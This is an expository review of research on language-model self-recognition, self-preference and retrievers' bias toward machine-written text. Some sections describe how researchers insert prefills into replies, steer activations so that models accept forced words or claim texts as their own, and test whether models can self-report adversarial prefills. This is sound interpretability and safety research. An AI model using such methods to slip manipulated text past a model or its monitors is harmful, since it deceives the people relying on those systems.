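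Adding the direction to the activations in the middle layers, at the right strength, made the model label every text as its own, and subtracting it made the model label none that way. Removing the direction entirely cut the share of texts the model labelled as its own from about 50% to under 30%, but had no effect on its answers to unrelated questions. Adding the direction only to the tokens of the text being judged, and not to those of the answer, also changed the model's answer, including which of two texts it picked as its own.

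The direction seems to combine an idea of "me" with an idea of how an assistant sounds. The texts that activated it most were cheerful and conversational, while those at the opposite end were hostile or technical. When the researchers asked the model whether it or someone else was Optimus Prime, adding the direction made it answer that it was.

The direction strongly affects whether the model claims to have written a text, but it explains little of how the model uses the evidence in the text. The model was more likely to claim texts that activated the direction more, but the correlations were only about 0.11 to 0.15. Removing the direction from the text's tokens made the model less confident in the correct answer in 53% to 58% of trials, where 50% would mean no effect.

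### Claiming the best answer

In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) adapted the security questions that banks ask their customers. Ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, each wrote questions whose answers should help them recognise themselves. All ten then answered the questions without being told their purpose. The researchers discarded answers that named a model or its maker, then asked each model to pick out its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

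To compare these conditions, they assumed that each answer gets a random score, that the model's own answer gets a fixed bonus, and that the model picks the answer with the highest score. Under this assumption, a model that picks its own answer from two 64% of the time would pick it from five about a third of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

Some models were good at picking out their own answers, often because of obvious habits. Llama 3 70B tended to open with a compliment or a show of enthusiasm, and Claude 3 Opus often began by explaining why it couldn't really answer. When answers were limited to 100 words, Opus was right 82% of the time if there was a complimentary or enthusiastic opening, but 62% of the time if there was neither such an opening nor a refusal. Models did no better on questions they had written themselves.

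On answers without these habits, Command R+ chose its own only 37% of the time and GPT-3.5 41%. A model that couldn't tell the answers apart would have scored 50%, so both chose other models' answers more often than chance. Weaker models tended to pick stronger models' answers as their own, while stronger models picked the answers they had written. The pattern was much the same when Davidson and colleagues asked the models which answer they preferred.

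St. Amand and colleagues found this in newer models too. They tested 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code, and compared them by Elo rating, a score based on people's votes between pairs of models. In paired comparisons, a model's recognition accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 Elo points it had over its rival. Models were nearly always right against much weaker rivals and did worse than chance against stronger ones. In these comparisons, models that recognised their own text more often also preferred it more often, and preference explained 61% to 89% of the variation in recognition, depending on the type of text.

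Quality may not be the whole explanation. The fitted lines put 21 of 23 models above chance when paired with an equally rated rival. St. Amand and colleagues take this as a sign of real recognition, but they didn't control for the length or correctness of the answers. More basically, an equal rating means that people like two models equally, but a judge may still prefer its own style. If it then identifies whichever answer it prefers as its own, it will score above chance without recognising anything. Self-preference would then cause the apparent recognition, the reverse of what Panickssery and colleagues proposed.

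### Naming the author

*Know Thyself?* tested ten models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. Each model then judged every text, first by saying whether the text was its own and then by choosing the author from the list of ten.

In the yes/no task, a model that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time. The models averaged 82% on the short texts and 72% on the long ones, which the paper treats as failure. But a model can score below 90% and still distinguish its own texts from others better than chance. One that said "yes" to 80% of its own texts and 20% of the others would be only 80% accurate.

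The paper's F1 scores are a better guide. F1 combines the share of a model's own texts that it identifies with the share of its identifications that are correct. The model in this example would score 0.44, and a model that labelled every text as its own would score 0.18. All ten models scored below 0.30, so their ability to recognise their own text was weak at best.

When choosing from the list, the models were right between 10% and 11% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. Only four or five of the ten ever named themselves as the author. For the long texts, 97.7% of their choices were GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40% of the texts. Some models wrote out their reasoning, in which they often linked good writing with these families.

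This task is harder than recognising a style, because the model must also match the style to a name. Nine of the ten models could reliably name their own family when asked who they were. But GPT-5 sometimes labelled "gpt-5" a made-up name, because its training data ended before its release. Low scores can therefore result from unfamiliar names as well as from a failure to recognise the text.

### Information that doesn't reach the answer

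Texts do contain clues to which model wrote them. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) points out that trained classifiers can identify the model with high accuracy. A model's activations also contain such clues. *LLM Self-Recognition* averages a model's activations over all the tokens of a summary and trains a linear classifier on them to separate the model's own summaries from human ones. The classifier's AUROC was above 98% for all four models, with or without the prompt. Lowercasing the text, removing punctuation and matching the lengths changed its accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

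The title overstates what this classifier does. When the researchers trained it on Llama-3.1-8B's activations and summaries, it was 98.0% accurate on Llama's own summaries and 98.7% accurate when Ministral-3-8B had written the machine summaries instead, so it had mostly learned to separate machine text from human text. The version trained on Ministral was more specific, with an accuracy of 99.9% on Ministral's summaries and 77% to 81% on those by Llama models.

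A classifier can succeed where the model's answer fails because it learns from thousands of labelled summaries which activations matter, whereas the answer depends on how the model was trained to use them. The model computes activations at every token, but it generates its answer from those at the last position. Information about the text has to reach that position through attention, which lets later positions draw on earlier ones. The model's training determines what attention picks up and how that affects the choice between "yes" and "no".

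Researchers can calculate a text's perplexity from the probabilities a model outputs, but the model doesn't receive the result as an input. To use perplexity to recognise its own text, the model would have to compare its earlier predictions with the tokens that followed, and learn that a good match suggests it wrote the text. *From Simulation to Enaction* finds that post-trained models process their own text differently, but this difference doesn't necessarily affect what they say about who wrote it.

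Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared how well models' activations and their answers distinguish human-written from AI-written text, using German chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries. In six base models and their post-trained versions, classifiers trained on the activations separated the two kinds of text well. The models' answers did not, and often ranked human texts as more likely to be AI-written than the AI texts.

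This reversal is different from a reluctance to answer "AI". A model that is only reluctant will give wrong answers but still rank the texts correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 behaved like this in Laubrock's pilot study. It called at most 14% of its own chat messages AI-written, but its confidence ratings ranked AI messages above human ones with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt. GPT-5.4 recognised at most 7% of its own messages, and its ratings were less accurate, with an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.73. The test was hard because the prompts had asked for messages that sounded like a real group chat, and Laubrock cut each message to 25 words.

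On average, post-training made the models' answers worse at separating human from AI text. To locate this change, Laubrock moved activations between versions of the same model from different stages of training. From the middle layers onwards, the change was in the positions after the text, where the model processes the question, rather than in the text itself, so post-training had mainly changed how the model used the information.

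More training could improve the answers, but not reliably. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the training data improved the model's answers on newspaper and textbook texts, but made it rank the chat messages the wrong way round.

### Why the results differ

Four features of the tests explain most of the disagreement between these studies.

Models usually recognise their own writing better in a pair of texts than in a single text, since they have more to read and can compare the two styles. Pairs also make it easy for a model to claim the better text as its own, whoever wrote it, so they produce both the highest scores and those furthest below chance. St. Amand and colleagues also presented the texts as the model's own earlier replies, which lowered the typical accuracy. With single texts in this format, every model's estimated accuracy against equally rated rivals was within 5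 percentage points of chance. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* studies how models notice a prefill within a reply, which may be a separate ability.

Models can tell their own text from human text more easily than from other models' text, but this may only require knowing how assistants write. *I know myself better, but not really greatly* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that models recognise something more specific to their own writing. It tested whether six models could tell human-written texts from machine-written ones, and five of the six did best when the machine texts were their own. GPT-4o, for example, had an F1 score of 71% with its own texts and 61% to 67% with those by other models. The advantage was small, and the other five models scored only 59% to 68% on their own texts.

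When the source article was hidden, Llama-3-8B's score for recognising its own XSUM summaries fell from 61% to 41%, which is worse than guessing. A summary of 20 to 30 words shows little of its writer's style, so the model probably relied on which facts the writer had picked from the article. Hiding the source made no difference on SAD, where the texts were about 400 tokens long.

**Some models usually answer "no" and others usually answer "yes".** *Style, Not Self* (2026) asked five models whether they had written single pieces of code. GPT-5 never answered "yes" to any of 1,668 items, and sometimes replied that it couldn't know. Claude Haiku said "yes" to at most 6%, while Grok and Gemini said "yes" to between 58% and 97%. The study therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of its own code that a model claims and the share of other code that it says it didn't write. A model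 that says "yes" equally often to its own code and to other code scores 50%, and the five models scored between 49% and 58%. Grok scored highest, claiming 89% of its own code and 72% of the other models' code.

A model's habit of giving the same answer can also hide some ability to recognise its own text. GPT-4 would have answered "no" to nearly every summary, but it gave "yes" a higher probability for its own summaries (0.04) than for human ones (0.01). Tests that compare probabilities, like those of Ackerman and Panickssery, can detect this difference, but many commercial models don't make their probabilities available.

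The newest models with results described here, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, came out before the stronger models of late 2026. The title of a November paper, *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), suggests much better performance, at least at telling human from AI authors. Better performance on that task wouldn't show that a model can tell its own writing from another model's, or that it uses perplexity to do so.

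## What changes inside a model when it reads its own text?

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey tested for implicit self-recognition by measuring the entropy of models' predictions as the models read different texts. Low entropy on a model's own text usually goes with low perplexity, but on another author's text a model can confidently predict the wrong next token.

### Chat replies, web pages and other models' answers

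In simulated chats, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own replies, compared with 1.74 on web text. An entropy of 0.02 corresponds to giving one token a probability of 99.7% and another 0.3%, while 1.74 is like choosing among five or six equally likely tokens.

This gap is weak evidence about authorship, because web pages and chat replies also differ in subject, style and format. It is fairer to compare different models' replies to the same questions. On 20 open-ended questions, such as how vaccines work, each of five post-trained models was least uncertain when reading its own replies. Uncertainty was 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token higher on other models' replies, equivalent to having 11% to 49% more choices for each token.

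The base model showed no such gap, and the effect grew with model size. G. and Lindsey also tested versions of OLMo-3 from successive stages of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (training a model to imitate example replies) and direct preference optimisation (training it to favour the better of two replies) were enough to produce some of the effect. This surprised G. and Lindsey because both methods train the model on off-policy text.

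A model can be a few tenths of a nat more certain on its own text without holding any information about authorship. Suppose a model's entropy is always 0.2 nats after a common word and 1.0 after a rare one. If 80% of the words it writes are common, its average entropy on its own text is 0.36. If another author uses common words only half the time, the model's average on that author's text is 0.60. The model is 0.24 nats more certain on its own text only because it uses common words more often, and its entropy is lower after them.

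Chat formatting also affects how a model processes text. G. and Lindsey report that the drop in entropy is concentrated in the Assistant's turn, the part of a chat that holds the model's replies. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, tested the effect of the Assistant label by placing the same text in an Assistant message, a user's message or a system message, which holds background instructions. In 13 of 25 open-weight models, the activations distinguished the Assistant version from the other two. The label tended to change next-token predictions more in models where more layers showed this difference.

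The text in this test didn't have to be the model's own, so the models were responding to the label. Seven of the 13 could also say which messages were theirs, and none of the other 12 could. When Li and colleagues replaced the small part of the activations that carried the label, the models they edited mostly stopped identifying their own messages as theirs. Part of the gap between chat and web text may therefore come from the label rather than from anything the model wrote.

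### How surprise affects the next prediction

To find out where the lower entropy comes from, G. and Lindsey tested how a single token changes the model's certainty. They kept the preceding text fixed and recorded the entropy of the prediction, H. Then they added one token with surprise S and recorded the change in entropy, ΔH. They repeated this with tokens from twenty ranks, starting with the most probable. The results roughly fitted a straight line:

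ΔH/H ≈ a(S − H)/H + β

H is the token's expected surprise under the model's predictions, so (S − H)/H is its excess surprise as a fraction of H. The model's sensitivity to that excess is *a*, and β is the relative change in entropy when S = H.

The table uses illustrative values, with H = 0.5 nats and *a* = 0.2.

| Token added | Surprise S (nats) | New entropy if β = 0 | New entropy if β = −0.3 |
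|---|---|---|---|
| Less surprising than expected | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| As surprising as expected | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| More surprising than expected | 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

An ordinary token leaves the model's entropy unchanged when β is zero and cuts it by 30% when β is −0.3. At −0.3, only a token with a surprise above 1.25 nats would raise the entropy.

G. and Lindsey fitted the equation in three settings: Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as it began replies to the 20 questions, the same model on 50 web passages without chat formatting, and the base model on the same passages. The sensitivity *a* was similar in all three, but β was near zero on web text for both models and strongly negative in chat. An unexpected token therefore makes both models less certain, and in a chat the post-trained model also becomes more certain after an ordinary token.

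The chat test covered only the start of the reply, where one word can determine much of what follows, so the negative β may partly reflect that position. The effect also can't be equally strong throughout a reply, because a 30% drop in entropy at each of ten tokens would leave less than 3% of the original.

The equation suggests why another model's reply might raise entropy, since it tends to contain more tokens that are unexpectedly surprising to the model reading it. But the base model has about the same sensitivity to surprise and shows no gap between its own text and other text, so this sensitivity can't be the whole explanation.

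G. and Lindsey suggest that post-training could start a cascade in which the model becomes more confident in chats, its replies then contain more low-surprise tokens, and those tokens make it more confident still. Their equation doesn't fully support this. At temperature 1, the average surprise of the tokens a model draws equals its entropy, however low that is. The equation's first term then averages zero, so any further fall in entropy must come from a negative β, which itself needs explaining. At lower temperatures the cascade could work, because the model draws tokens that are less surprising than its entropy implies.

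G. and Lindsey tested whether surprise affects the model's next prediction by changing its activations. They grouped activations by how surprising the latest token was and averaged each group. Then they pushed the model's activations towards one of these averages at a time, in the first 40 of its 80 layers. The entropy of the next prediction rose when they pushed towards high surprise and fell when they pushed towards low surprise. The text didn't change, so the model's internal record of surprise must affect its certainty.

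The activations also contain a record of entropy, but pushing it across a range of 0.93 nats moved the actual entropy by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 nats on web text. The two tests used different layers and strengths, so their results aren't exactly comparable.

### Replies that start with the wrong topic

Post-trained models also narrow their choice of topic before they write the first token. G. and Lindsey wrote eight open requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampled 50 replies to each at temperature 1. For all eight, the post-trained model repeated its most common topic more often than the base model did, and it covered fewer topics.

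They then tested what happens when a reply departs from the expected topic. They paired each open request, such as "Think of a food", with a specific one, such as "Describe haggis". They took the first few words of the model's answer to the specific request, such as "Haggis is", and used them as a prefill after both requests. The prefill is on-policy after "Describe haggis" but off-policy after "Think of a food", even though the model wrote it.

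In all eight cases, the post-trained model's entropy over the rest of the reply was higher when the prefill was off-policy. The base model showed the reverse, perhaps because naming a topic narrows an otherwise open reply. One sentence in the paper reverses the post-trained result, but the figure and section heading agree with each other.

This is better evidence than the comparison between models, because the same words by the same author had different effects after different requests. It also means the signal depends on whether the words fit the context, not only on who wrote them.

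The phrasing of the prefill may matter as well as its topic. When the model answered an open request about physics without a prefill, it began "The concept I've chosen to explain is". A reply to "Think of a food" that starts with "Haggis is" skips this kind of introduction, so it would be unusual even if the model had been about to choose haggis. A prefill such as "The food I've chosen is haggis" would help separate the effect of phrasing from the effect of topic.

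### Noticing a prefill

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct could also report some prefills when asked. G. and Lindsey told the model that there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the start of its reply. It had to answer the question, analyse its answer, and classify it as "prefilled" or "not prefilled".

To see what the verdict depended on, the researchers changed the model's stored record of the request, the numbers called keys and values that each layer saves for every token and attention uses later. Once the model had finished its answer and was about to analyse it, they replaced the keys and values for the open request with those for the matching specific request. They left the activations for the answer unchanged.

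When the model received a prefill about haggis, this replacement made the answer fit the stored request. In the five topics where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the probability of a "prefilled" verdict fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to 0.16 in one topic and below 0.01 in the other four.

The replacement could also produce a false alarm. When the model had chosen a different food itself, the stored request for haggis no longer matched its answer, and the model reported a prefill that hadn't happened. The effect appeared in all eight topics, though the researchers counted a success if the replacement worked at any point they tried in the reply.

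G. and Lindsey then split the effect of the replacement into two parts: the part within the directions that represent surprise and entropy, and everything else. Adding only the surprise and entropy part left the verdict unchanged, while adding only the rest reproduced the full effect. They concluded that explicit detection of prefills uses a different mechanism from the one that lowers entropy.

That conclusion is well supported for this test, because the verdict flipped even though the surprise recorded while the model processed the answer stayed the same. The explanation in terms of intentions is less certain. G. and Lindsey think the model compares its answer with a plan it stored while processing the request, but the replacement numbers also contain the request itself. If they now represent "Describe haggis", the model could accept an answer about haggis simply because it fits the request.

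### Forced words in Claude

Lindsey found similar behaviour in Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The experimenter asked the model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but forced it to answer with a random word, such as "bread". When the experimenter asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called the word an accident.

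Lindsey then added the activation pattern for "bread" while the model read the original sentence, before it reached the forced word. He got this pattern by comparing the model's activations when it was asked to talk about bread with its average activations for other words. With the pattern added, Claude Opus 4.1 was more likely to accept the word as intended, and it made up a reason for having said it.

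The experiment used 50 sentence-word pairs. As a control, Lindsey also added patterns for unrelated words, and he reports how much more the right pattern reduced apologies than the control did. Adding the right pattern only after the forced word had no similar effect. Of the nine models tested, Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the strongest effect, and many of the others showed it to some degree.

Lindsey concluded that these models check what they said against their earlier internal state. But the added pattern may have made "bread" seem relevant to the sentence, and therefore a sensible answer when the model reconsidered the question. The models could still copy the sentence correctly, so the pattern hadn't replaced the text, though it could have changed what the model associated with the text. Lindsey also notes that the experiment used few prompt wordings, that models never encounter added patterns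 in training, and that the patterns may carry other meanings.

### The Assistant as a point of comparison

Post-training mainly teaches a model to play one character, the Assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) recorded activations while models played many characters, and found that the default Assistant sits at one end of the main direction along which the characters' activations differ. A model that seems to recognise its own text may therefore only be recognising text that sounds like the Assistant.

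G. tested this in his companion study, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*. He had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles as each of 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. The model then judged, as each character and as the plain Assistant, whether it had written the summaries. As the Assistant, it claimed the librarian's summaries with a probability of 0.89 and the pirate's with 0.05. In a separate comparison, it claimed the base model's summaries about as confidently as its own.

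For each character's summaries, G. calculated the Assistant's entropy minus the character's own entropy. The larger this gap, the less often the Assistant claimed the text as its own, with a correlation of −0.81. This is a much stronger link with predictability than Ackerman and Panickssery found in the smaller Llama model, but the characters' exaggerated styles could explain it. Pirate talk, for example, makes the Assistant less certain of the next word and also signals that the Assistant didn't write the text.

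When the model judged as a character close to the Assistant, such as the professor, a similar gap between the judging character and the writer still predicted the claims, but it didn't for distinctive characters such as the pirate and the dragon. The best predictor for them was the Assistant's entropy on the text minus the judging character's. If the Assistant's entropy on a summary were 1.2 nats and the pirate's 0.9, the difference would be 0.3 nats and the pirate would be more likely to claim the summary.

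G. checked whether another character could replace the Assistant in this calculation. For seven of the eight most distinctive characters, the Assistant ranked among the three best of 23 possible points of comparison. For characters similar to the Assistant, it ranked between 15th and 22nd. His predictions for a character he had left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.47 with its actual claims, so the rule captures only part of the pattern.

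The rule resembles a likelihood ratio between two authors. G. speculates that the model compares the character it is playing with the Assistant because those are the only two authors it can readily represent. That would also explain why the pirate claimed the dragon's text with a probability of 0.97 while the dragon claimed the pirate's with only 0.30, since both texts are very unlike the Assistant's and the model would not compare the two characters directly. But the evidence consists of correlations between entropies, which aren't the probabilities of the actual words, and it all comes from one model.

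G. measured how quickly a model adapts to unfamiliar writing by comparing its surprise at replies written in character, such as a detective's, under the original instructions and under a plain Assistant prompt. Over the first 20 tokens, surprise was two to three times as high under the Assistant prompt, but the difference had shrunk considerably by the 80th token. Differences in average surprise between authors may therefore be clearest near the start of a text.

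### Do two routes explain the conflicting results?

Wataoka and colleagues found that language models acting as judges favour predictable text, while Ackerman and Panickssery found that a model's claims of authorship don't follow low perplexity. G. and Lindsey suggest that both results can be true if surprise affects how a model processes a text but its answer about authorship depends on something else.

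Tests of newer models also suggest that noticing inserted text, or a prefill, is largely separate from reacting to it. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found almost no correlation between how well models detected a prefill and how often they returned to their usual opinion after one. An unfamiliar style mainly affected detection, while an unfamiliar opinion mainly affected whether the models returned to their usual one. Models are also often poor at explicitly detecting prefills. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) found that none of ten open-weight models did so reliably.

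The explicit route that G. and Lindsey identified may not be the one models use in Ackerman and Panickssery's tests. A model checking for a prefill can compare its reply with the request earlier in the same conversation, but a model reading an old summary in a new conversation has no stored plan to check it against.

The companion study also makes the separation less clear. G. shifted the model's activations along a direction that tracks entropy while the model judged whether it had written a summary. A strong shift towards low entropy made the model claim nearly every summary as its own, and a strong shift towards high entropy made it reject nearly every one. Information about entropy can therefore influence the model's explicit answers.

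But the push changed the model's answers about its own summaries and human ones alike, so it affected the model's willingness to say "me" more than its ability to tell them apart. When G. pushed only on the summary's tokens, the model claimed fewer of its own summaries whichever direction he pushed, and it never started claiming the human ones. He concludes that several overlapping signals contribute to self-recognition. He also found that self-recognition shares features with the model's ability to identify famous human authors, which suggests that a model may partly treat itself as another author with a familiar style.

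The effect of post-training may likewise depend on what a model is asked to identify. Laubrock's models became worse on average at telling human from AI text after post-training, but Laubrock suggests that it could still improve a model's recognition of its own output.

G. and Lindsey acknowledge that they don't know how a model determines whether text is on-policy. The model may use style, the Assistant's character, stored plans or a mixture of these. They also don't know how surprise comes to change entropy, or fully understand how the effect develops during training. Some of their experiments used only Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and the other models in their comparisons were much less capable than the strongest available. Their prompts were simple, so the results may not carry over to agents, whose own words are mixed with documents and the output of other programs.

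None of these experiments asked a model to rate a text's quality, which is the largest gap for the perplexity account. The fall in entropy occurs mostly in the Assistant's turn, but a judge usually reads its own answer inside a user's message, so the signal may be weaker when a model acts as a judge. Researchers could test whether the signal affects ratings by pushing a judge's activations towards low surprise while it reads one of two equally good answers. If its rating of that answer rose, the internal record of surprise would be a cause of the preference for predictable text.

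## Why do search systems rank machine-written documents higher?

A search system doesn't write the documents it ranks, so it has no text of its own to recognise or favour. If it ranks machine-written documents above human-written ones with the same meaning, there must be another cause, and low perplexity is an obvious candidate.

### How a neural retriever scores a document

Older search methods such as BM25 score a document by the words it shares with the query, and give rare words more weight. A neural retriever uses a language model to turn the query and each document into lists of numbers, called embeddings. It then multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results to get a score, called the dot product. If the query is (0.6, 0.8), a human passage at (0.5, 0.7) scores 0.86 and a machine rewrite at (0.6, 0.7) scores 0.92, so the rewrite ranks higher. Real embeddings often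 have 768 numbers. Some systems then pass the top results to a re-ranker, a slower model that reads the query and document together.

Many retrievers start from BERT, a 2018 language model that learns to predict hidden words from the text on both sides. Developers then train it to score relevant passages above others, which are called negatives. In supervised training, people have marked the relevant passages, usually for queries from MS MARCO, a large collection of searches. In unsupervised training, a program makes pairs of related text, for example by cutting two pieces from one document.

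### Human passages and their rewrites

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) coined the term "source bias" in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*. They had Llama 2 rewrite 5,183 scientific abstracts (SciFact) and 109,739 Wikipedia passages (NQ320K), with the prompt "Please rewrite the following text". They also had ChatGPT rewrite the abstracts. They didn't give the models the search queries, and they gave each rewrite the same relevance label as its original.

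To check the rewrites, the researchers and their colleagues compared 50 pairs from each collection without knowing which was which. They judged the two versions equally relevant in 100% of the SciFact pairs and 98% of the Wikipedia pairs, and equally well written in 86% and 90%. Retrievers also did about equally well searching only the human texts or only the rewrites.

The bias appeared when both versions were in the same collection. On SciFact, a neural retriever called ANCE put a relevant machine rewrite first for 24.7% of queries and a relevant human abstract first for 15.3%. The difference is 9.4 percentage points, but Dai and colleagues divide it by the average of the two figures and report −47%, with the minus sign indicating a preference for machine text. The re-ranker monoT5 had a larger gap, at 39.7% against 19.7%. BM25 favoured the human abstracts, perhaps because people wrote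 the queries and the rewriting had replaced some of the words that the queries shared with the abstracts.

The rewrites were more predictable to BERT than the originals, and Dai and colleagues suggested that this made them easier for retrievers to match. BERT predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it, so its perplexity differs from the left-to-right perplexity used for judges. Perplexity is also usually the exponential of the average surprise, but this work reports the average itself.

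### The case for perplexity

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity-Trap*, tried to show that low perplexity causes the higher scores. They had Llama 2 rewrite documents at different temperatures. Lower temperatures produced text with lower perplexity under BERT, and ANCE gave that text higher scores. The correlation between perplexity and score was below −0.8 in all three collections. But temperature can also change other things, such as word choice or how much detail the text keeps. Human raters found almost no differences in relevance, but they checked only 20 documents per temperature in each collection.

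The researchers then drew a causal graph, a diagram of what affects what. In it, a document's source (human or machine) and its meaning both affect its perplexity. The meanings of the document and the query determine the document's true relevance to the query. The retriever's score depends on true relevance, as it should, but also on perplexity, which biases the score.

Meaning affects both perplexity and score, so a plain correlation between the two could mislead. Wang and colleagues therefore used a method from economics called two-stage regression. They first predicted each document's perplexity from its source alone, and then used the predicted perplexity to explain the retriever's score. With only two sources, the two steps reduce to a single fraction:

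effect of perplexity = (average machine score − average human score) / (average machine perplexity − average human perplexity)

If rewrites score 0.2 higher and their perplexity is 0.4 lower, the estimated effect of perplexity on score is −0.5. The estimate was negative in 16 of 18 combinations of retriever and collection, and 10 of those negative estimates were statistically significant.

The method's main weakness is that the fraction is negative whenever machine text scores higher and has lower perplexity, whatever the reason for the higher score. If a retriever preferred formal wording, and rewriting made text more formal, the estimate would be the same. The method is valid only if a text's source affects its score through perplexity alone. Wang and colleagues state this assumption in an appendix, but it is the claim in dispute.

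The estimates also don't always match the rankings. On TREC-COVID, a collection of medical papers, a retriever built on RoBERTa strongly favoured machine documents among its top three results, with a relative difference of −48%. But its estimated effect of perplexity was positive, which would mean it favours *less* predictable text.

### Do language modelling and retrieval training overlap?

Wang and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why a retriever would respond to perplexity. They compare two gradients, which show how a small change in a document's embedding would alter the language-modelling loss and the retrieval loss. The language-modelling loss falls as the text becomes more predictable, and the retrieval loss falls as the document's relevance score rises. Under three conditions, each entry of one gradient is a positive multiple of the matching entry of the other. A small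 change that makes the document more predictable would then also raise its score.

The first condition is that the averaged embeddings of a query and a relevant document point in the same direction. The second is that the weights BERT uses to turn embeddings back into words form a matrix W with WWᵀ = I. The third is that retrieval training leaves the encoder as the exact inverse of that decoder. If the third condition held exactly, the decoder would recover every word of every document with certainty, and all documents would have the same perplexity. The condition can therefore hold only roughly.

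The theory predicts that retrievers better at language modelling will be both more accurate and more biased. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy tended to rise with language-modelling ability, with Contriever as the exception.

### Correcting for perplexity

Their proposed correction, Causal Diagnosis and Correction (CDC), subtracts the estimated effect of perplexity from each score:

corrected score = score − effect × perplexity

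If the effect is −0.5, a human document with a score of 10.0 and a perplexity of 2.4 gets a corrected score of 11.2. Its rewrite, with a score of 10.1 and a perplexity of 2.0, gets 11.1 and drops below the original.

Wang and colleagues estimated the effect from 128 training examples for DL19, a set of general web queries, and applied that estimate to three collections. The table averages their results over six retrievers. Bias is the size of the relative difference, regardless of direction. Accuracy is NDCG, a standard score that gives most credit for relevant documents near the top, shown here on a scale of 0 to 100. Both are calculated from the top three results.

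| Collection | Bias before (%) | Bias after (%) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL19 (web) | 28.5 | 11.7 | 73.5 | 73.6 |
| TREC-COVID (medicine) | 54.1 | 24.2 | 61.5 | 59.5 |
| SCIDOCS (science) | 8.4 | 19.0 | 12.8 | 12.3 |

The correction more than halved the bias on two collections. On SCIDOCS, where most of the six retrievers had shown little bias, it created a strong preference for human text in four.

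A successful correction wouldn't prove that perplexity is the cause, because subtracting any feature that differs between human and machine text would narrow the gap. It's also unclear whether every retriever should be corrected. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a rewrite may be more coherent and pleasant to read, in which case the correction could hurt readers even if it helped human authors.

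### Retrievers before and after training

If the bias comes from an overlap between language modelling and retrieval, it should appear in many kinds of retrievers. Xion and Nejdl (2026) point out in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* that earlier studies had tested only fully trained retrievers, all trained on MS MARCO. They compared unsupervised versions of four retrievers with versions given further training. The table shows the relative difference for the top result in two of the retrievers, using the rewrites made by Dai and colleagues. Positive numbers mean a preference for human text.

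| Further training | Contriever, SciFact | Contriever, Wikipedia | E5, SciFact | E5, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +19.9 | +17.7 | −117.2 | +51.0 |
| MS MARCO | −25.5 | −22.6 | −37.7 | −17.2 |
| Human texts from the same collection | −16.5 | +96.4 | −10.0 | +43.7 |
| Machine rewrites of those texts | −57.1 | −49.7 | −16.7 | −5.7 |

Before supervised training, Contriever favoured human text on both collections. This is hard to reconcile with the gradient argument, which covers retrievers that average all token embeddings, as Contriever does. Training on MS MARCO reversed the preference, although the documents and their perplexity under BERT had not changed.

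The other retrievers provide weaker evidence, because the MS MARCO training seems to have damaged them. E5 ranked a relevant Wikipedia passage first for 53% of queries before the training and 25% afterwards. One of the two AugTriever models fell from 46% to 10% on SciFact. Contriever's accuracy rose, but Xion and Nejdl used a public version that someone else had trained.

They also tested directly whether perplexity affects the scores. They attached BERT's word-predicting layer to each retriever's encoder to measure how predictable a text was to that retriever. They then compared each relevant human passage with its rewrite and checked whether the version with lower perplexity also had the higher score. If lower perplexity raised a text's score, this should happen in well over half of the pairs, but the rates were mostly close to 50% or below it. On SciFact, the rate was 42.2% for the unsupervised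 Contriever and 46.1% for the version trained on MS MARCO. With about 300 queries, chance could easily explain the 46.1% but probably not the 42.2%.

This test also has a weakness. BERT's word-predicting layer was built for BERT's original encoder, and further training changes that encoder. The resulting perplexities may be noisy, which would pull the agreement towards 50% even if the retriever did respond to predictability.

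### What relevance labels teach a retriever

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections from *Cocktail* (Dai, 2024), a benchmark that mixes human documents with machine rewrites. The score is the human share of the top five results minus the machine share, with higher places counting more. It runs from −1 (all machine) to 1 (all human). A ranking with machine documents in first, third and fifth place and human documents in second and fourth scores −0.28.

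The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine text in all 70 combinations of retriever and collection, by about 0.1 on average. The five general-purpose embedding models and three unsupervised retrievers gave mixed results. Huang and colleagues then trained the three unsupervised retrievers on relevance labels from MS MARCO. Their average scores across the 14 collections, where negative values favour machine text, fell from 0.17 to −0.09 for SimCSE, from 0.02 to −0.07 for Contriever, and from −0.02 to −0.11 for E5.

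One explanation is that the relevant passages used to train retrievers differ from the negatives in style as well as relevance. In MS MARCO, passages that people marked as relevant have lower perplexity than the rest of the collection and use slightly rarer words. Machine rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways, so a retriever that learns to reward the style of relevant passages will also reward machine text.

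The mathematics of the usual training method shows how this can happen. For a given query, the ideal score of a document is, apart from a constant,

ln(probability among relevant passages / probability among negatives)

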